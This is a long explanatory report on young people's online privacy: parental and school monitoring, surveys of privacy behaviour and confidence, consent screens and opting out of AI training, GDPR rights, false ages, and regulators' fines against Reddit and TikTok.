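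The ICO also found that children who discussed online privacy with their parents every week were more likely to feel that privacy settings kept them safe. Katie Searle, its director of children's strategy, concluded that "Frequent, open conversation works". Her conclusion goes further than the finding, which is about how safe children feel. Families who talk every week may also differ in other ways that explain the result, such as how much time the parents have.

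### Why children notice parents more than companies

Theo, 8, posted videos of himself on YouTube. His father said he checked them first, and also worried about strangers talking to Theo on Roblox. Theo also pressed a button on a consent pop-up, agreeing to share his precise location with 141 vendors and 71 advertising partners. He told the researchers he had pressed it "to get it away" and thought "consent" meant "close".

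When a parent or teacher monitors a child, the child usually sees something happen as a result. Mason's mother looked at his behaviour record every day and asked him what had happened in the lesson. When Jack, 9, lost points on ClassDojo, a similar app, for talking over another pupil, his mother messaged the teacher to ask why, and the teacher explained. Celeste, 14, argued that her mother's time limits did not apply to an iPad from school because her mother had not bought it. Her mother replied that if she had to give consent for the iPad, she had to be able to see what was on it. Each of these children knew who was watching and what they had seen, and could answer back.

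Theo saw the request once, when he wanted to do something else, and none of the companies ever asked him where he had been. Children in the first round of interviews likewise found the risk of companies holding their data abstract compared with what their friends might do with it.

Parents also talk about some risks more than others. In the ICO's poll for its April 2026 campaign, 90 per cent of parents had discussed screen time with their child in the past month, but 21 per cent had never talked to them about online privacy. At school, young people may have no choice about their privacy. Amy, for example, could not have refused her Chromebook without also refusing her homework.

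It is partly reasonable for children to pay more attention to people they know. A girl whose mother sees that she went somewhere forbidden may be kept home on Saturday, whereas an advertising partner's copy of the same location may never affect her in a way she can trace. Parents and teachers are also not always open to negotiation, as the father's rule about the tracker shows.

Monitoring by parents and data collection by companies can depend on the same record, however. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, reported that the family location-sharing app Life360 was selling users' precise location data to data brokers. In early 2022 the company said it would largely stop. Before then, a teenager and her parents could have agreed in detail on who in the family could see her location without considering the brokers.

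### The case that monitoring keeps young people safe

Supporters of monitoring argue that adults can only act on warning signs they see. One British mother used an app to track her daughter's lunch spending because she feared the girl was hardly eating. Some parents would never discover such a problem any other way, although the spending would look the same if a girl were sharing a friend's sandwiches.

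The usual evidence that school monitoring software works is a count of interventions. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, repeats a report by the monitoring company Gaggle that police and schools intervened in 1,400 cases in one year. That count does not measure how many of the students were in danger, or how many would have got help anyway. A convincing test would compare student outcomes at similar schools with and without the software.

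Companies also argue that the law requires monitoring. An executive at Lightspeed, which sells monitoring software, made this argument about the Children's Internet Protection Act when asked about a Texas school district. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, was suing the district to make it disclose how far its monitoring went. The act requires schools that receive certain federal internet funding to monitor minors' online activity. But it also states that they do not have to track the internet use of any identifiable person, so schools that scan each student's messages do so by choice.

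Schools use the software for discipline as well as safety. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 70 per cent of teachers said their school or district used monitoring to find breaches of disciplinary policy, compared with 47 per cent for mental health crises and 45 per cent for threats to others. About half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew someone was monitoring them.

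That reluctance could weaken the safety case for monitoring, because software cannot flag what a student decides not to write. Murray asked ChatGPT for help with his mental health partly because no human was involved, and he panicked when he thought one might be. A boy like him might well keep such questions off a school account, or not ask them anywhere.

### The case that monitoring teaches children to accept surveillance

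Revealing Reality argues that children who grow up closely tracked by parents, teachers and platforms may come to see this as normal and expect it elsewhere. They may also take fewer risks in class if every small misbehaviour is permanently recorded and reported to their parents. The study did not measure either effect, so the researchers present both as possibilities.

Some of the findings fit the argument that monitoring teaches children that being watched is normal. Few of the children questioned their school platforms, and location sharing had become an ordinary part of friendships and relationships. One primary teacher described a boy who carried a GPS tracker on a museum trip because his father worried about where he was. She thought the boy had started to worry too, which suggests that tracking may also teach children that the world is dangerous.

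In American surveys, nearly nine in ten teachers reported monitoring in every school year from 2021–22 to 2024–25, while students' comfort with it fell from 63 to 49 per cent and then rose to at least 57 per cent. The initial fall suggests that exposure alone does not make students accept monitoring, but each survey questioned different students, so the results cannot show how any one student's view changed. In 2024, comfort was slightly higher at schools that monitored than among students overall, at 60 against 55 per cent for non-LGBTQ+ students and 38 against 35 per cent for LGBTQ+ students. Students may get used to monitoring, or may find it less troubling in practice than they expected.

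Young people may be willing to accept monitoring without being used to it or knowing much about it. Alex, 16, went to a British school that he described as "against technology", where he carried a paper homework planner and had to put his phone in a signal-blocking sleeve each morning. He wanted the school to hand out iPads, and when the researchers asked about the drawbacks, he suggested that staff could spot-check how pupils used them. But in CDT's *Growing Student Privacy Risks* (2021), 82 per cent of students said that they should have a say in how schools use their data, which suggests that most do not accept it passively.

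## How knowledge turns into privacy behaviour, and for whom

Most young people in the European survey of 2021 worried about misuse of their data, but young people who worry often do very little about it. Dina, who took part in *Children's Data Lives* from the start, said at 15 that "no one's going to read" the terms people agree to online. Researchers have several explanations for this, and which one is right matters in practice. Warning a 15-year-old about what an app collects won't help much if she already knows and thinks nothing she does will make a difference.

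### Four explanations

The *privacy paradox* is the finding that people who say they are concerned about privacy often do little to protect it. Researchers have variously attributed this to social pressure, convenience, privacy settings that are awkward to use, and lack of awareness.

The *privacy calculus*, introduced by Laufer and Wolfe in 1977, is the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Suppose a 17-year-old shares her location with an app to see which friends are nearby. If she values this more than she fears what the company might do with the data, her choice is consistent with sincere worry about privacy. However, the theory works best if she knows roughly what she is giving up. A child who doesn't realise that YouTube can guess her age cannot weigh that risk.

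People experience *digital resignation* when they want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) calls it a rational response to consumer surveillance and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it. A resigned teenager expects companies to get her data whatever she does, so she sees time spent on privacy settings as wasted and doesn't weigh the pros and cons of sharing.

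The last explanation is that young people have no real choice. A teenager may know exactly which button protects her data and, unlike the resigned teenager, believe that it works, but not press it because doing so would shut her out of the place where her friends talk.

### Data as currency

The main evidence for a lack of choice comes from the earlier rounds of *Children's Data Lives*. After the first round, in 2024, Revealing Reality wrote that data was often the "only available currency" children had online. An adult can sometimes pay for a service instead of handing over data, but most children have little money of their own. Ezra, 16, thought that if you wanted an app, you had to "let the app take some of your data". Mason, then 13, wouldn't call this sharing, because he had to give the data to log in.

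Other children shared data in exchange for extras. Daniel, then 12, could play the game Brawl Stars without an account but made one to get a new "skin", or costume, for a character. His decision fits the privacy calculus fairly well because he could have refused and kept playing. Ezra's fits it badly because he would have had to go without the app. "Currency" covers both cases, but a child has much more choice when sharing data is optional than when the app requires it.

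In the second round, Revealing Reality found that the younger children still mainly gave data in exchange for what they wanted, and that watching adverts had become another routine way to get it. Gwen, 8, watched them to get new skins in a snake game, and Farah, 11, to carry on after losing. The children saw this as a normal trade.

Some apps pay users real money. Tester Up pays for surveys and other tasks, starting at 5p for a two-minute survey, but British users must earn £20 and then pass a face check before they can withdraw anything. At the lowest rate, earning £20 takes 400 surveys, or more than 13 hours, though some tasks pay more. The company requires users to be 18 or over, but researchers who entered an age of 15 could still use the app. The sign-up survey asked for gender, household income and postcode, so a 15-year-old could give away details about her family before earning anything.

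"Currency" is the researchers' word, and many of the children did not notice that they were exchanging anything. Bryanna, 12, always accepted cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor, and thought she was collecting actual biscuits. Her case suggests that some inaction, at least among younger children, comes from not knowing there is anything to decide, rather than from weighing drawbacks against benefits or giving up.

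### A survey of voice assistant users

Campbell and Shrestha (2026) compared some of these explanations in *Privacy by Voice*, a survey of 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who had used a voice assistant such as Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in the previous month. These assistants keep a microphone ready for spoken commands, often in a shared room. The researchers asked four questions on each of five subjects and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

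| Subject | Example of a question | Average for that question | Average for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Do you worry about being recorded without knowing or agreeing? | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Perceived benefits | Does the assistant save you time and effort? | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| Transparency and trust | Do you trust manufacturers to handle voice data responsibly? | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| Privacy self-efficacy | Can you stop the app recording when you don't want it to? | 2.88 | 2.97 |
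| Protective behaviour | How often do you delete your voice history? | 2.47 | 3.03 |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

The scores for risk (3.61) and protective behaviour (3.03) measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a privacy paradox. A 3 for worry can't be compared with a 3 for deleting recordings. It is more useful to look at whether people who worry more also do more to protect their privacy.

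The average for protective behaviour also combines high and low scores. In *From Framework to Practice*, Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) found that respondents scored 3.98 for refusing certain features to keep their privacy, but only 2.41 for reviewing app permissions and 2.47 for deleting their history. Many young people do protect themselves, then, but mostly by refusing features. Refusing takes one tap when the request appears, while reviewing permissions means remembering to do it and finding the right menu.

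### The model as two equations

Campbell and Shrestha used a path model, which estimates how several things relate to one another when some of them may act through others. Here, the other scores could affect protective behaviour directly, or affect privacy self-efficacy ("confidence" in the equations below), which could then affect behaviour. The model amounts to two equations:

confidence = 0.434 × trust + 0.121 × benefits + 0.018 × risk + error

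protection = 0.373 × confidence + 0.343 × risk − 0.130 × benefits + 0.010 × trust + error

Each score is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the respondents' answers spread. The 0.373 means that if someone is one standard deviation above average in confidence and average on her other scores, she is expected to be 0.373 standard deviations above average in protection, or about 0.29 points on the five-point scale. The model accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in each outcome. "Error" covers the rest, which comes from things the model leaves out. The 0.018 and 0.010 are too small to distinguish from zero.

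An effect that runs through confidence is the product of the two paths that make it up. For trust, this is:

0.434 × 0.373 = 0.162

The direct path from trust to protection is only 0.010, so nearly all of the estimated effect of trust passes through confidence. Campbell and Shrestha conclude that believing a company is open doesn't lead young people to protect themselves unless it also makes them feel capable.

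Even so, young people who trusted the companies more did not protect themselves much more. The simple correlation between trust and protection was only 0.045, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the model, trusting respondents' greater confidence was linked to more protection (about +0.17), but they also worried less (about −0.09) and saw more benefits (about −0.05), which offset most of this. If a company persuaded its users to trust it more, they might therefore become more confident and less worried but protect themselves about as much as before.

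### The efficacy gap

Worry had a clear direct link to protective behaviour (0.343) but almost none to confidence (0.018), which Campbell and Shrestha call an efficacy gap. Young people who feel at risk want to act, but worry doesn't make them feel able to, so confidence has to come before action.

For a respondent with average scores for trust and benefits who is one standard deviation above average in worry and one below in confidence, the model predicts a protection score of about 3.01, almost exactly the average. If she were equally worried but one standard deviation above average in confidence, her predicted score would be 3.58. If she were low on both, it would be 2.48. Confidence makes a large difference to what worried people do, but worried people with low confidence still do more than people who are low on both. In this model, confidence adds to the effect of worry but is not a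 condition for it. The researchers did not test whether the effect of worry grows as confidence rises, which they would have needed to do to show that worry achieves nothing without confidence.

They also call confidence the strongest predictor of protection, but its estimate is only 0.03 larger than the one for worry. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so it is safer to treat the two as equally important.

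The survey also can't show that confidence causes action. Everyone answered once, so the researchers couldn't see which came first. A 19-year-old who deletes her voice history every month will probably become confident that she knows how. Some people also tend to rate themselves highly on every question, which would link the two scores even if neither affected the other. The respondents chose to take part after seeing flyers, emails or LinkedIn posts, or hearing through schools, universities and personal contacts, and most could claim a payment. The researchers relied on what respondents said they did and did not check whether anyone had deleted anything.

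### How the explanations fare

Worry and protection were modestly correlated in this sample (0.31), with worry alone accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation in protection. This doesn't fit the strict version of the privacy paradox, in which concern makes no difference to action.

The results went in the direction the privacy calculus predicts. Respondents who saw more risk protected themselves more, and those who saw more benefits protected themselves slightly less, though benefits mattered much less than risks. Respondents who saw more benefits were also a little more confident, and confidence went with more protection, which shrank the overall effect of benefits from −0.130 to about −0.085. Campbell and Shrestha suggest that finding an assistant useful may help people learn to manage it.

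Resignation is harder to judge, because none of the questions asked whether people had given up. Respondents did score lowest on trusting companies and on feeling that companies were upfront (2.30), as one would expect if companies encourage helplessness. In the team's earlier focus groups, some participants felt that devices would record them "no matter what". But another, who distrusted the settings as much as anyone, had physically disconnected their phone's microphone and used a Bluetooth one for calls. The young Europeans in Gagrčin and colleagues' study who felt harmed tended to give up, whereas the Canadians who worried more did more to protect their privacy. Perhaps people act when they worry that something might happen but stop trying when they believe it is already happening, though neither study tested this.

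The survey's evidence is weakest on lack of choice, because voice assistants are fairly easy to do without, and 190 of the 469 respondents said they rarely used one. Giving up Snapchat is much harder for a 15-year-old, so a similar survey about social media might find that confidence matters less.

Parents' control of an account can also limit young people's choices on a voice assistant. Even a confident 16-year-old can't delete recordings if only her mother can open the account. Nearly half of the families in the second round of *Children's Data Lives* had at least one smart home device, and a parent often ran it. Celeste's mother used the family's devices to talk to her children in other rooms and could see on her phone when they were watching television.

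The survey also did not test respondents' knowledge. The closest question asked them to rate their own understanding of what companies collect, and the researchers combined it with questions about trust and fairness. The path from "transparency and trust" to confidence might therefore come from knowing more, trusting more, or feeling well informed.

### Gender, age and how much people use the assistant

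To compare groups within the same 469 answers, Campbell and colleagues counted daily and weekly users as heavy users and everyone else as light users.

| Group | Risk | Benefits | Confidence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male (241) | 3.59 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.03 |
| Female (174) | 3.56 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Non-binary (15) | 4.22 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.32 |
| Aged 16 to 18 | 3.44 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 2.97 |
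| Aged 19 to 24 | 3.85 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 3.16 |
| Light users | 3.72 | 2.43 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| Heavy users | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

Older respondents, light users and non-binary respondents all reported doing more to protect their privacy than their comparison groups, and were less confident and more worried. Some of these differences, including the confidence gaps by age and use, are small enough to be chance, and 15 non-binary respondents are too few to say much. Still, the table casts some doubt on the idea that people need to feel confident before they protect themselves. Across these groups, worry is a better guide than confidence to who protects themselves.

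Heavy users were much more enthusiastic about the benefits, but not reliably more confident about privacy. Daily use seems to teach people how to get useful results from an assistant rather than how to limit the data it keeps. It is unclear whether heavy use makes people worry less about the risks or whether people who worry less become heavy users.

Male and female respondents worried about equally, but male respondents were about a quarter of a point more confident. Based on the model, a gap of this size should produce a difference in protection of about 0.08 points. The actual difference was 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size. The confidence gap is probably real, but there is little sign that it leaves young women much less protected.

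Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants*, estimated their model separately for male and female respondents. The direct path from worry to protection was stronger for male respondents (0.424) than for female respondents (0.233). The path from trust through confidence to protection was stronger for female respondents (0.489 × 0.469 = 0.229) than for male respondents (0.400 × 0.330 = 0.132). The researchers suggest that building trust may matter more for young women and explaining risks more for young men.

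It is too early to advise schools to teach girls to trust companies and boys to fear them. Campbell and colleagues compared ten paths for girls and boys and found no significant differences by their own standard, a probability below 5 per cent of seeing a gap that large by chance. Three results fell between 5 and 10 per cent, but with ten comparisons at least one such result is quite likely even if the groups don't differ at all. The researchers call these findings exploratory. Such teaching could also harm girls if the companies didn't deserve their trust.

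### Education, achievement and income

Young people's awareness of profiling seems to vary more with education than their worry about data misuse does. The Weizenbaum Institute's *We and AI* (2021) covered 2,889 people aged 18 to 30 in six European countries. Among those with a high level of education, 78 per cent said they frequently noticed that online content was based on their past behaviour, compared with 63 per cent of those with a low level. About 56 per cent of the highly educated group felt able to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, compared with 43 per cent of the low-education group. The gap in worry about data misuse was about half as large, at 72 per cent of the highly educated group and 65 per cent of the low-education group.

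Less educated young people worried nearly as much as the others but were less likely to notice personalisation or to feel able to judge it. If confidence helps people act on their worries, as the Canadian model suggests, this group is at the greatest disadvantage. But this is a guess, because the Weizenbaum survey covered AI in general and did not link these answers to privacy behaviour. The real divide may also be wider, because the respondents came from online panels, which tend to attract well-educated people who are comfortable online.

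Newer data from South Korea show a similar pattern among younger people. *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles differ in academic self-efficacy and subjective well-being* (Lee, 2026) uses a 2024 survey of 3,959 middle and high school students who had used generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The students rated their own ability to check AI's answers, communicate with it, use it creatively and use it ethically, which included awareness of privacy. Lee then used a statistical method to group students with similar answers, which placed 47 per cent in a group with higher self-ratings and 53 per cent in a group with lower ones.

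The percentages here are recalculated from Lee's figures on the make-up of each group, to show what share of each kind of student was in the higher group. It included 53 per cent of boys and 40 per cent of girls. Among students who described their grades as very high, 61 per cent were in it, compared with 26 per cent of those who described them as very low. The gap by family finances was smaller than the gap by grades, at 53 per cent of students who considered their family well off and 40 per cent of the few who considered theirs poor. Students in the higher group also reported more teaching about generative AI, including about privacy and copyright.

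The groups differed in level on all four abilities, and any method that has to split a smooth range of scores in two will produce a high group and a low group, so this split isn't evidence of two kinds of teenager. The scores are also self-ratings, not test results. Students in the higher group were more confident about schoolwork and happier with their lives, even after Lee allowed for gender, school level, grades and family finances. AI skills may help with both, but it is equally possible that some students think well of themselves in general. The survey can't show whether teaching raised the scores or whether keener students remembered more lessons.

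In the Canadian and Korean surveys, boys or young men rated themselves higher than girls or young women did, and in the European survey men were more confident than women about judging AI. Confidence can be compared with protective behaviour only in the Canadian survey, where male respondents were more confident but did hardly any more than female respondents to protect their privacy.

### Talk at home

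Young people's chances of learning about privacy also depend on who talks to them. Some children in the first round of *Children's Data Lives* knew in general terms that companies used their data, often from school lessons or overhearing adults. Wang and colleagues found a similar link, and in the ICO's 2026 survey, weekly talks were associated with feeling safer.

Fewer teenagers use this source of help as they get older. Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology* reports that 54 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds turn to parents or guardians to learn healthy online habits, compared with 19 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds. Google, which promotes its own supervised accounts in the same article, concludes that parents should start early. That is sensible, but early conversations are unlikely to cover all the new risks that come after 15, when a teenager may start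 using a chatbot for personal advice, looking for work online or selling clothes through an app that asks for her bank details.

Parents also differ in what they teach. In the first round, some parents helped their children get round age checks so that they wouldn't be left out. In the second, some told their children about offers they had seen on social media for making money online, or encouraged them to download particular apps. These families talked about the internet, but the children learnt that handing over personal details is a good way to get things. A survey that measures only how often families talk would miss what parents teach.

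### Confidence without knowledge

Educators who try to raise young people's confidence need to know whether that confidence is justified, and a small Irish survey shows how hard this is to find out. *Exploring How Young People Navigate the Evolving Online World* (Esfandiari, Aşçı and colleagues, 2025) asked 11- to 19-year-olds to rate their online skills from 0 to 5. Fifty-two per cent gave themselves a 5 for knowing what personal information not to share, and 51 per cent did so for knowing whom not to share a password with. Two-thirds said they had used privacy settings themselves.

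The same young people then judged whether eight news headlines were real or fake. The share who got each one right ranged from 27.5 to 51.4 per cent, with an average of about 41 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because they match a count out of all 109 participants, so people who skipped a headline seem to have been counted as wrong. Those who answered may have been right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

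As in the ySKILLS survey, the high self-ratings and the test were about different skills. Respondents rated themselves highly on privacy, but the headlines tested their knowledge of the news, so the gap isn't clear evidence of overconfidence. Only 11 to 17 per cent gave themselves the top mark for spotting manipulated pictures, made-up stories and other false content, the skill on which they then did badly.

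Only 27.5 per cent of the Irish respondents said they had come across algorithms when using digital media, although 61.5 per cent used YouTube, where algorithms choose the recommendations. At least a third of all respondents therefore used YouTube without reporting an encounter with an algorithm. Some will have known that YouTube selects videos for them without knowing the word "algorithm", and others may have skipped the question. A teenager can honestly give herself the top rating for keeping her passwords private without knowing that a video app tracks what she does.

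The sample is too small and selective to show how common this is among Irish teenagers. Schools sent the invitation to parents, 397 of whom agreed, and 214 of their children started the survey. After the researchers removed incomplete responses, 109 were left.

Misplaced confidence can also make a young person less careful. An earlier audit by the Canadian team found that turning off Alexa's voice history might not take effect for up to 36 hours. Suppose a 17-year-old turns it off just before a private conversation, while her less confident brother, who doesn't know where the setting is, unplugs the device before his. In a survey like Campbell and Shrestha's, she would score higher for confidence and could well score higher for protection, though only his conversation went unrecorded.

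## What settings and legal rights let young people control

Most privacy controls do less than a user might expect. One Alexa setting, for example, can take 36 hours to work. Young people usually see a consent screen first and a delete button last, if they get that far. In the EU and the UK, the GDPR also gives young people rights that apply even if an app has no button for them.

### Consent at sign-up

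Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, through a clear action, and knows what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In the UK, children can consent for themselves from the age of 13, and a company that relies on consent needs a parent's for anyone younger, according to *The UK's data protection regulator calls for urgent action*, a briefing by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis. Each EU country sets its own minimum age, between 13 and 16.

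Real sign-up screens can fall well short of this. Revealing Reality found that people could not use MyFitnessPal, the calorie-counting app, unless they agreed to let it process sensitive data, send their data to the United States and share it with 117 vendors. The transfer abroad surprised Dina, 17, when she read the app's privacy policy. The terms require users to be 18, but the app only asks them to enter an age. If each vendor's privacy policy took ten minutes to read, reading them all to make an informed decision would take about 19 and a half hours.

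The GDPR discourages companies from making people consent to data use that a service doesn't need. A calorie counter has to process data about what its users eat, but it probably doesn't need to share that data with 117 vendors. A regulator or court might therefore reject users' consent to this sharing, but the company can continue until one does.

Refusing can also be much harder than agreeing. HexaAway, a block-matching game that Bryanna, 14, played, asks users to share data, including their precise location, with 305 partners. One button accepts everything, but refusing means switching off the options one by one. With one switch per partner and two seconds per switch, that would take about ten minutes. Some of the switches cover "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests, so players need to know that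 refusing consent does not necessarily stop the sharing.

Gwen, 9, played TeacherSimulator, a game that asks for consent to share data with 319 partners but does not ask for a name or age. A 9-year-old in the UK cannot legally give that consent herself, and the game has no way to determine her age.

### Default settings

Good default settings protect young people even if they know nothing about privacy. The UK's Children's code, which took effect in 2021, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, including chatbots. Under the code, companies should give children a high level of privacy by default and keep location tracking and profiling off unless they have a compelling reason not to. *Beyond the OSA/DSA*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that courts must take the code into account, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. OpenAI's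 decision to leave model training on for teenagers is somewhat at odds with the code.

Some defaults, such as a private account, protect a user's privacy only from other people. Turning off an app's location access in the phone's settings does more, because it stops the app from getting an exact position from the phone, whatever the user agreed to in a pop-up. The company can still estimate the user's location from their IP address.

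Apps can also persuade users to change a default. In Landlord, a game in which Mason, 15, had "bought" a local restaurant, a character tells players that they can play without location tracking but will lose some features. The game's privacy policy lets the company use players' location to offer them "special deals, sales, and bargains".

### Opting out of model training

To use this control, young people have to know that their own conversations are used for training, which Shiv did not realise when he looked at the setting. Switching it off keeps new chats out of training, but it doesn't delete them, stop the company using them for other purposes, or change models already trained on earlier chats.

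Suppose a company's "model" is just the average age of 1,000 users, 15.2, and a 12-year-old wants her data removed. The company can do this exactly:

new average = (1,000 × 15.2 − 12) ÷ 999 ≈ 15.203

A language model contains billions of numbers, and training adjusts them in a long series of small steps. Each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so taking out one conversation would change every step after it. Removing its influence exactly would mean training the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to check that no trace of the conversation remains.

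In Europe, people can also object when a company relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using their data. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train AI on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU, and offered them a form to object. It excluded under-18s' accounts from the training. A 15-year-old whose account gave her age as 19 would have lost that protection without knowing it, and would have had to find the form herself.

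### Seeing the data

The right of access lets people in the EU and the UK ask a company for a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. It covers the data they provide, the data traces they leave and the data inferred about them. They can also ask who has received the data. Teenagers who understand the right can use it themselves.

Even basic personal data can be hard to find in an app. Revealing Reality looked for the birth date that users had registered on three apps. On Instagram and Snapchat, it was three steps from the profile page. TikTok did not show it under "account information", so users had to request a copy of their data and download it as a compressed file. The date was easy to find in that file on a computer, but on a phone, which most young users would have, the researchers scrolled through 40 pages to reach it.

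A company's download tool may also leave out data that people have a legal right to see. The TikTok files that Kondo and colleagues' participants received contained viewing records but not the videos' titles. A teenager might have to write to a company to see what it has inferred about her. To do that, she would need to know that the inferences exist and that she has a right to them, and seeing the data would not change what the company does with it.

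### Correcting the data

People can also have a company correct inaccurate data. For young people, the obvious example is a false birth date, but they usually have a reason to leave it uncorrected. A 15-year-old whose account lists her age as 18 may lose features if she corrects it, and an 11-year-old may lose the account.

Inferences are harder to correct. If an app gives a viewer a high score for interest in dieting because she watched diet videos for a school project, the company can argue that the score accurately reflects what she watched. When a company corrects data, it normally has to tell anyone it shared that data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

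### Deleting the data

Someone who wants all their data deleted has to know who holds copies. Deleting a chat or an account removes the company's main copy, usually after a delay. Vendors that received the data may still have copies, and so may Google's chat reviewers, whose copies are no longer linked to an account.

The GDPR's right to deletion is particularly strong for people who agreed to an online service as children, and they can still use it as adults. A 20-year-old can ask a company to delete what she shared at 14. The company must normally pass the request on to anyone it shared the data with. It can refuse the request in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim.

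TeacherSimulator shares players' behaviour, IP addresses and cookies with 319 partners. Gwen's parents could write to all of them, but because the game has no accounts, a partner may not be able to tell which records are hers, and it doesn't have to collect more information to find out. Resetting the phone's advertising identifier, a code that companies use to recognise a device across apps, makes it harder to link new records to old ones but doesn't delete any records.

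Regulators can make a company destroy algorithms built with children's data, which children can't do themselves with a delete button. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company formerly called Weight Watchers of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy both the data and the algorithms it had built with it.

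### What a false age takes away

Many protections for minors depend on the age in the company's records. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will turn 18 in those records when she is 15, and may lose her teenage protections three years early. Alex, 16, thought he was about 12 when he joined Instagram and believed that the minimum age was 16. If he claimed to be 16, his account became an adult account when he was about 14. The minimum was 13, so he needed to add only one year.

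The children in the study often registered with a false age or couldn't recall entering one. Revealing Reality links this to adverts some of them saw, such as betting offers on Alex's TikTok and a bingo site that YouTube advertised to Daniel, 13. Adverts can also reach the wrong people for other reasons. Frankie, 14, bought sweets through TikTok's shop, which requires buyers to be 18.

Lying about age is easy. When the researchers entered an age under 13 in ChatGPT, they could cancel the error message, change the birth year and carry on. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 British 11- to 17-year-olds for the government in May 2026, and 39 per cent said they had got round an age check at least once. Twenty-four per cent of all the children said they had done so by pretending to be someone else, usually someone older, and 45 per cent of those had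 given a false birth date, or about 11 per cent of all the children. That figure is probably too low, because many will have forgotten a date they typed years ago or never thought of it as a check.

Companies can restore the protections by estimating age from behaviour or scanning faces, but they then collect more data about everyone, including people who gave their real age.

### The main rules in December 2026

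| Rules | Whom they protect | Main requirements | What a company has to know about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU and UK) | Everyone, with extra care for children | A legal ground for using data; rights to see, correct and delete it, and to object | Whether a child is old enough to consent |
| Children's code (UK) | Under-18s | 15 design standards, including high privacy by default | Enough for the level of risk, unless everyone gets the protections |
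| Digital Services Act (EU) | Under-18s on online platforms | No adverts based on profiling | Whether a user is a minor, "with reasonable certainty" |
| Children's privacy rule (US) | Under-13s | A parent's consent before collecting data | Whether a user is under 13, if the service isn't aimed at children |

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using a minor's profile to choose which adverts to show her. A platform can still show a 15-year-old an advert for trainers next to a basketball video. It can also use her profile to recommend videos, though the largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The ban covers platforms where users share content with the public, so it may not apply to private conversations with a chatbot. Platforms don't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a minor who gives a convincing false birth date can still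 be shown adverts based on her profile.

The FTC amended the American rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need a parent's separate consent to share a child's data with other companies, unless the sharing is integral to the service. The FTC said sharing for advertising or to train AI does not count as integral. Companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely. Parents, not children, have the right to see and delete the data, so a parent could see what a 12-year-old has told a chatbot in confidence.

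The FTC left the age limit at 13. Americans lose these protections when they turn 13 and then depend mainly on state law. California, for example, requires companies to get permission from 13- to 15-year-olds themselves before selling their data. The limit also helps explain why so many services set their minimum age at 13, which gives younger children a reason to lie about their age.

The UK government plans to ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027, according to the *Fact sheet* (2026) from DCMS, the department responsible for digital policy. The ban would not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp. Livestreaming and contact with strangers would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. The ban would make reliable age checks more important and give more children a reason to get round them.

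### Enforcement

Until July 2025, Reddit barred children under 13 but did not check users' ages. ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) explains that Reddit therefore had no lawful ground for using the data of the many under-13s the regulator believed were on the site. Reddit also allowed teenagers to join but had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025. Wraight's *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (2026) reports that Reddit withdrew its appeal against the fine, and that the regulator announced on 4 December 2026 that the fine was final.

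The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Reddit's 2024 revenue was about $1.3 billion, which would put its maximum fine at $52 million, or roughly £40 million. It was fined perhaps a third of that. The ICO had already fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590.

TikTok's case took much longer. The ICO fined it £12.7 million in 2023, about £9 a child, for unlawfully using the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* that the company lost an appeal in August 2026. It agreed to pay the following month, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). A child who was 12 in 2020, when TikTok was breaking its own age rule, was about 18 by then.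 The children get none of the money, which goes to the government except for a capped amount the ICO can keep for its costs.

TikTok has faced much larger penalties than Reddit. In 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined the company €345 million, partly for making teenagers' accounts public by default in 2020. The Irish Examiner's *TikTok reaches £293m settlement over alleged breach of children's privacy* (2026) reports a settlement about 20 times the size of Reddit's fine.

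Regulators also get companies to change without fining them. Platforms' changes had affected close to 5 million child users since the ICO began its current push on the Children's code in April 2024, according to *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex. Snapchat promised stronger age checks, and both Snapchat and Instagram improved their location-sharing features. The ICO was still considering action against six high-risk services.

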